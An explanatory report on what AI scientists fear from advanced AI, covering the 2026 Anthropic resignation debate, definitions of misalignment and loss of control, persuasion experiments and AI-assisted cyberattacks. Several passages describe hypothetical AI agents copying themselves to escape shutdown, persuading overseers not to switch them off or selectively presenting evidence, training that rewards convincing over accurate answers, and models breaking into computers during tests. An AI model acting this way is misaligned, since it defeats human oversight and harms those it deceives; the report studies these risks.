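# What AI scientists fear from advanced AI: manipulation, cybercrime, loss of control and extinction

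## Who is warning and what they mean by catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Many of the scientists who built the field now warn that more advanced AI could cause catastrophes. They fear mass manipulation, cybercrime, biological weapons, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems and, at worst, human extinction. Others in the field think the most serious warnings are mistaken or draw attention away from harm that AI already does.

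Until September 2026, the debate over catastrophic risks from AI was mostly among specialists. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

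The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports the complaint more fully. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that a race would force corner-cutting later.

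The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed but stayed at the company. This was less usual for a senior employee than leaving with a warning, as others had done before. (*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.) Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he rated the risk from existing models as low and was worried about AI that develops and improves itself. He did not explain how such an AI would kill people.

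Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an "online panic" as people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate human extinction. Many refused to believe that the researchers meant it. The blogger Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* listed some of their alternative explanations, such as a campaign for regulation or an attempt to raise AI companies' share prices. Others reasoned that anyone who truly believed it would be bombing data centres, not posting. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned public share sale, which added to the suspicion. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is evidence against a financial motive, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. That evidence doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic. Goedecke probably has the better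 reply to the marketing theory, which is that AI researchers have been writing about this risk since the mid-2000s, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The size of the audience is weak evidence for anything. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar post, got 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference in audience mostly to timing. Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies build, so Coxon found a public ready for alarm. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it, which can happen as readily with true warnings as with false ones.

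### How the warnings grew

Warnings about AI are about as old as the computer. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) begins its history in 1951, when the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would not be able to stop them. In 1965, I. J. Good, another British mathematician, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which could design better ones again. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the idea of an *intelligence explosion* to this argument. The term now means the very rapid progress that would follow if AI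 systems did the research that produces better AI and kept speeding that research up.

For decades none of this had much to do with working systems. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some of the field's most eminent people changed their minds in public. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because he found it hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from using it for bad things. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reports that he also had a more distant fear, that AI might get rid of humanity if it learned to read and write code without human intervention. Hinton said he had no quarrel with Google but wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how his words affected the company.

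Yoshua Bengio gives the most detailed account of such a change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book warning about superhuman AI that people fail to control. He understood the argument but thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4, a stronger model released in 2023, unsettled him further because its designers had probably made no fundamental changes and had just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He came to think that human-level AI might be five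 to twenty years off, and his reading on safety convinced him that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Bengio grants that bias may still colour his thinking, but self-interest seems an unlikely source of it, because the conclusion made him doubt the worth of his own career.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio; Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; professors from Chinese universities;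 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook and another large AI developer, had signed. The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. But this also meant that people who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was and what to do about it could all sign.

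Governments that met at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 set up the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. Bengio is hardly a neutral chair, but the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of extinction forecasts, as well as Hinton.

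### From a trained model to an agent

A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a *weight*. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly text and images from the internet, rather than writing rules for what it should answer. An algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is to predict the text that comes next. This first stage, *pre-training*, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and it leaves the model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving.

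Developers then shape the system's behaviour. Much of that work is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, the *reward*. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before answering, which helps with harder problems.

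A model on its own can only produce replies. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a memory, and let it work through many steps by itself. Asked to help with a trip, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent can open the airline's site, compare fares, pay, and try another route if the payment fails. A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent may have acted already. Developers cannot fully predict an agent's behaviour because it comes from training, not written rules. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts, says there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they do not.

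### What the words mean

In the debate about advanced AI, it is useful to define a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, such as a laboratory-made disease that kills several million people. Surveys of experts use their own thresholds, so their numbers are not always comparable. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. If AI systems ran every economy and army, and nobody could ever overrule them again, that would be an existential catastrophe even if every human were still alive. The slang term *p(doom)* means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

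Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the feared routes to disaster into two kinds: people use powerful AI as a weapon, or they lose control of it. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, made the same distinction when the panel released its findings. He said that science offers no guarantee against catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the systems act on their own or malicious people use them (United Nations, 2026).

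*Misuse* is harm that people cause deliberately, using AI as a tool. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In such cases, the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot instead of the coin, and nothing in training had revealed this. The reward can also be flawed. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not improve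 their accuracy.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they order it to shut down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also leave out a slower version, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting.

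A misaligned system can still be under human control. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment, through misuse, if someone instructs a system to escape oversight because they are malicious or believe AI should be free.

### From manipulation to extinction

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by their source. *Malicious use* covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* cover ordinary unreliability and loss of control. *Systemic risks*, which include lost jobs and weakened human judgement, come from wide adoption even when every system works as intended. The table instead lists the concerns that matter most to the debate about catastrophe, in rough order of scale.

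| Concern | Category | Evidence that Bengio and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Malicious use | In experiments AI content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing; real cases exist but are not yet widespread |
| Cybercrime | Malicious use | Criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations |
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices, and added safeguards |
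| Loss of control | Malfunction | Rudimentary forms of some relevant abilities in laboratory tests |
| Extinction | None of its own; the extreme end of loss of control | Theoretical argument, on which experts disagree |

There is less evidence for the more severe harms, partly because nobody can collect statistics on extinction, so confidence about the first two rows of the table should not carry over to the last. The table covers only research published before December 2025, when Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The evidence has changed since then, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, though ABC News notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

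These concerns have separate rows, but they overlap because many of the same abilities are involved. Manipulators want AI that is persuasive, and Bengio and colleagues also list persuasion among the abilities that could help a system escape control, since it could persuade an overseer not to stop it. Hacking skill is useful to a criminal gang, and it would also help a system copy itself to new machines or resist being shut down. Either a person or an AI system could use a biological weapon for mass killing. So a scientist who mainly fears loss of control has reason to watch progress in cybercrime closely, and a safeguard against one danger may give some protection against another.

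### Who counts as an AI scientist

The term "AI scientist" is used loosely, and the most vocal people do not always qualify. The signatory list of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* makes a workable distinction between "AI Scientists", who have a record of AI research at universities or companies, and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic run companies but are in the first group. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is in the second, along with Bill Gates and a congressman. By the same standard, Coxon and Hubinger are AI scientists, though much less eminent than Hinton. Hinton backed the warning again in September 2026, as did the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

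Equally serious researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so the eminence of those giving the warnings does not settle the question. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues surveyed find extinction plausible. Others find it implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the disagreement is about future systems, and evidence from current ones can inform it but not resolve it.

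Some of the disagreement is about what caution requires. Bengio cites a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers should take precautions anyway.

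## Manipulation and mass persuasion

People who warn about AI manipulation may mean any of three dangers. Propagandists can use AI to make false content cheaply and in bulk. A campaign, company or government can use a chatbot to persuade people one at a time. An AI system could also manipulate people to pursue a goal nobody gave it. AI-generated propaganda is already common, but there is little sign that it has changed many minds. Chatbots are very persuasive in experiments but much less so in ordinary use. Manipulation by an AI system for its own ends is still mostly a prediction.

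### False content in bulk

Most of the known political cases involve state-linked propagandists or election campaigns. They use language models to write articles and posts, create fake bylines and translate the results, and they use other models to make pictures and video of things that never happened. The fear is that voters will come to believe false things or stop trusting true ones.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation.

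Models can also do some of the organising. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports the company's first tests of whether a model can plan and run an influence campaign with no human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half when safeguards were removed. Anthropic judged that these two would still need substantial human direction.

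Propagandists rarely struggled to produce content, however. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that AI helps them write more and translate better but doesn't help them reach people credibly. Later cases mostly support his view. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, the China-linked accounts achieved basically nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community". Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the community's website were copied from elsewhere, and that OpenAI's models had not written the site's content. Copying articles was already easy without AI. But OpenAI can only report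 the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a bigger test, because domestic campaigns have the money to distribute what they make. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed a Republican candidate cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. After the vote, Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) noted that James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates (a *deepfake* is a realistic fake image, video or voice). His victory is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect, because he might have won by more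 without them. Republican strategists also think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

Another fake about Talarico suggests that AI tools could offer a way round the distribution problem. The day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, accused him of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's falsehoods, which gave them more credibility than a social media post could. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

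### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a fake article, a chatbot can answer a reader's doubts, and whoever writes its instructions picks the side it argues for. This could do harm even if the chatbot never lies, because opinion could drift towards whoever has the most persuasive system.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, in an experiment that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its position after the debate were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. If a human had a 50% chance of achieving this, GPT-4's chance would be just under 65%. Without the personal information, the increase in odds was 21.3%, which could have been due to chance.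 The 81.7% figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%.

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since led much larger studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's ratings an average of about 12 points further on this scale than those of a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

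The researchers also varied four things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Lever | What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Models with ten times the computing power | 1.6 points | Rose with size when later training was the same |
| Further training | Open models with and without training for persuasion | 2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
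| Density of claims | Instructions to argue from facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 points | Fell sharply in the most persuasive models |
| Personalisation | Models with and without information about the user | 0.4 points | – |

The persuasion training used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This took a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much money could build a strong persuader and avoid the safeguards on large companies' models. Developers' ordinary training also matters. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly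 more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The small effect of personalisation conflicts with Salvi and colleagues' result and with the common fear that AI will find each person's weaknesses. The larger study deserves more weight here because it had more than 90 times as many participants and tested three methods of personalisation, none of which added more than a point.

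Making many checkable claims worked best. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying in itself did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* quotes a similar finding from Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments in *Nature*. Accuracy more likely fell because a model under pressure to produce 20 or more facts in one chat runs out of true ones.

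*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could out-persuade skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

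The AI's advantage again came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

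These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable, while the humans' effect was not. A conversation the week before an election could therefore matter more than one several months earlier.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a short AI conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change minds and the worst of eight ways to get people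 to sign, though it still increased signing. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, so someone who wants action may not need to change anyone's mind.

### From experiments to elections

All these studies paid people to sit through a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant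 for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by one point, a shift too small to distinguish from zero.

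Weak models do not explain the result. One of the two models on the platform was Claude Sonnet 5. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared an earlier Claude Sonnet with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Velez and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the Sonnet family tends to be more persuasive. Both models on the platform also did well when the researchers had people discuss basic income with them directly.

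A bigger reason for the secret campaign's small effect is that people had so little exposure to the argument. The assistant found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret campaign never met the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did meet it moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a full debate.

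Ordinary voters also give chatbots few chances to influence them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People mostly asked about facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than whom to vote for. Chatbots can still cause harm by accident. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Campaigns do not have to wait for voters to raise politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and sometimes to persuade them. These exchanges are closer to the open conversation than to the secret campaign, although a voter can ignore a text.

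The experiments only partly support another common objection, that people discount sources they distrust. Participants in Velez and colleagues' open conversation could see what the chatbot was doing and rated it as much more biased than one that discussed a neutral topic, but it still changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-made has not been found to make it less persuasive either. Distrust may do more to make people stop using a chatbot. Even the secret campaign made participants slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, and outside a paid study they could have switched to a competitor.

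Existing loyalties are probably a stronger defence. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, points out that models trying to improve people's opinion of a national candidate persuaded only those who had started out opposed. The effects were weakest in the polarised United States.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon concludes that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. The evidence mostly supports him on elections. But Velez and colleagues, who found a small effect, tested only one policy, using deliberately restrained instructions and an AI with no special training for persuasion. They accept that even an effect that small could matter in a close race.

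### Persuasion as a route to power

If persuasive AI does work at scale, it will help the people who control it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns, companies and states may get the best systems, although cheap ones could help small charities compete. Even if everyone had the same access, developers would still decide which positions their models promote. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A developer could bias answers much more subtly. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could still detect this by asking a chatbot the same questions over time, since secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in its output.

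Bengio is concerned about AI systems that pursue their own goals. In AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he warns that an AI agent may become able to form an individual connection with people and "persuade humans to act in ways that suit it". He adds that in the longer term AI might no longer need people to do things in the physical world. Until then, a system with no body could persuade someone to carry a package or unlock a server room, or talk an overseer out of switching it off. If this is right, keeping AI away from robots and weapons would not be enough to make it safe.

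The argument depends on the system having an aim that its operators do not share. No persuasion experiment has tested this, because the researchers always chose the goal. The argument also depends on people doing what the system asks. They sometimes did in the petition study, and in another test AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. Someone asked by an AI to disable a safeguard has far more reason to refuse or to tell a colleague.

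Scarce attention is a weaker objection here than it is for elections. A system would need to win over only a few people in the right positions, rather than millions, and some of them read its output all day for work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system might not need to lie. It could highlight the evidence that suits it and leave out the rest, while its overseers relied on it for much of what they knew. The post states that it does not justify this claim strongly. Still, the experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate suggests that ordinary training can unintentionally push a model somewhat in this direction.

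Fading effects would also be less of an obstacle, since an overseer talks to the system every day. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth over eight weeks, but their assistant made only brief, occasional remarks, and Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated full conversations still need to be tested.

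## Cybercrime and attacks on computer systems

Most of the money lost to cybercrime is lost because criminals persuade people to send money or give up a password, and persuasive AI can help them do it. Other criminals break into computer systems to steal data, to spy, or to lock an organisation's files until it pays (*ransomware*). AI helps with this too, and security agencies have reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Most of these attacks exploit weaknesses that the owners could have fixed. People disagree about whether owners will fix them quickly enough and whether attacks could ever cause a catastrophe.

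### Why cheaper attempts matter

If a criminal's attempts succeed 1% of the time and each success yields $5,000, an attempt is worth $50 on average. If each attempt takes a few hours of skilled work and costs $200, the criminal loses an average of $150 and would do better to look for a richer victim. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $5, the criminal gains an average of $45, or about $45,000 over a thousand attempts.

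The lower cost also makes more victims worth attacking. If 1% of attempts succeed, a criminal who spends $200 on each one profits only from victims who would yield more than $20,000. At $5 an attempt, the threshold falls to $500, low enough to include small shops, dentists and many households. Modest improvements in security also deter criminals less. If a victim who would yield $5,000 takes precautions that halve the success rate, an attempt still returns $25 on average, five times its cost. The criminal would lose money only if the success rate fell below 0.1%.

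AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to automate several stages of a break-in, from studying the target to stealing data. Much of this work used to require an expert. Expertise still helps. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* quotes an official who attributes the growing danger to AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

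The third change is that AI can shorten the search for flaws in programs, in some cases from years to minutes. A flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker finds it until the program's users install a correction, called a *patch*, and AI does not make a hospital or a council install patches any sooner. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, now wants them to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations are far from doing so. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that even hackers with links to governments often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists.

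### Losses and attacks so far

People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, up from $10.3 billion for 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The breakdown of the 2025 losses gives only limited support for attributing this increase to AI, even though it followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts fraud at 85% of the 2025 total. The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell that a voice or a profile was fake, but it would have to be several times higher to explain most of the increase since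 2022.

The evidence on break-ins is newer, and it changed within weeks. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise mainly to software that security testers use to probe their clients' systems. Attackers have combined this software with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

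Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The 260 million in the title is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. Xinhua does not attribute the surge to AI, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. The timing fits the British finding, but a single flaw in a widely used product could also cause such a jump, so the Japanese figures are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear.

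On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The warning's title calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order from the Trump administration requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name the targeted agencies or say who was responsible. Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

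### Forecasts of losses

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them to forecast the losses that people would report to the FBI in two scenarios, one with slow AI progress and one with rapid progress. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

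| Year | Losses with slow AI progress | Losses with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress therefore adds about 52% to losses in 2031. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion or more by then. Many respondents expected deception to be a main driver, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages.

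These forecasts look low. Losses grew by 26% in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast even for rapid progress. The panel also answered before the autumn's rise in attacks. But growth rates like this rarely last, and banks may get better at stopping fraud.

### Mythos and the tests of hacking skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defences.

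Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic feared that a general release would give attackers this ability before anyone had fixed the flaws, so it gave early access to selected organisations that build or protect important software.

The head start was probably short. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the original Mythos Preview. Restraint by one company helps only until a competitor catches up. Some members of the forecasting panel took this restraint as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict new models soon, while others thought that voluntary restraint made government action less likely. On 12 June, after Anthropic had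 released the later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company with sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

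| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its ranges. The UK's AI minister said the government had not expected any model to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

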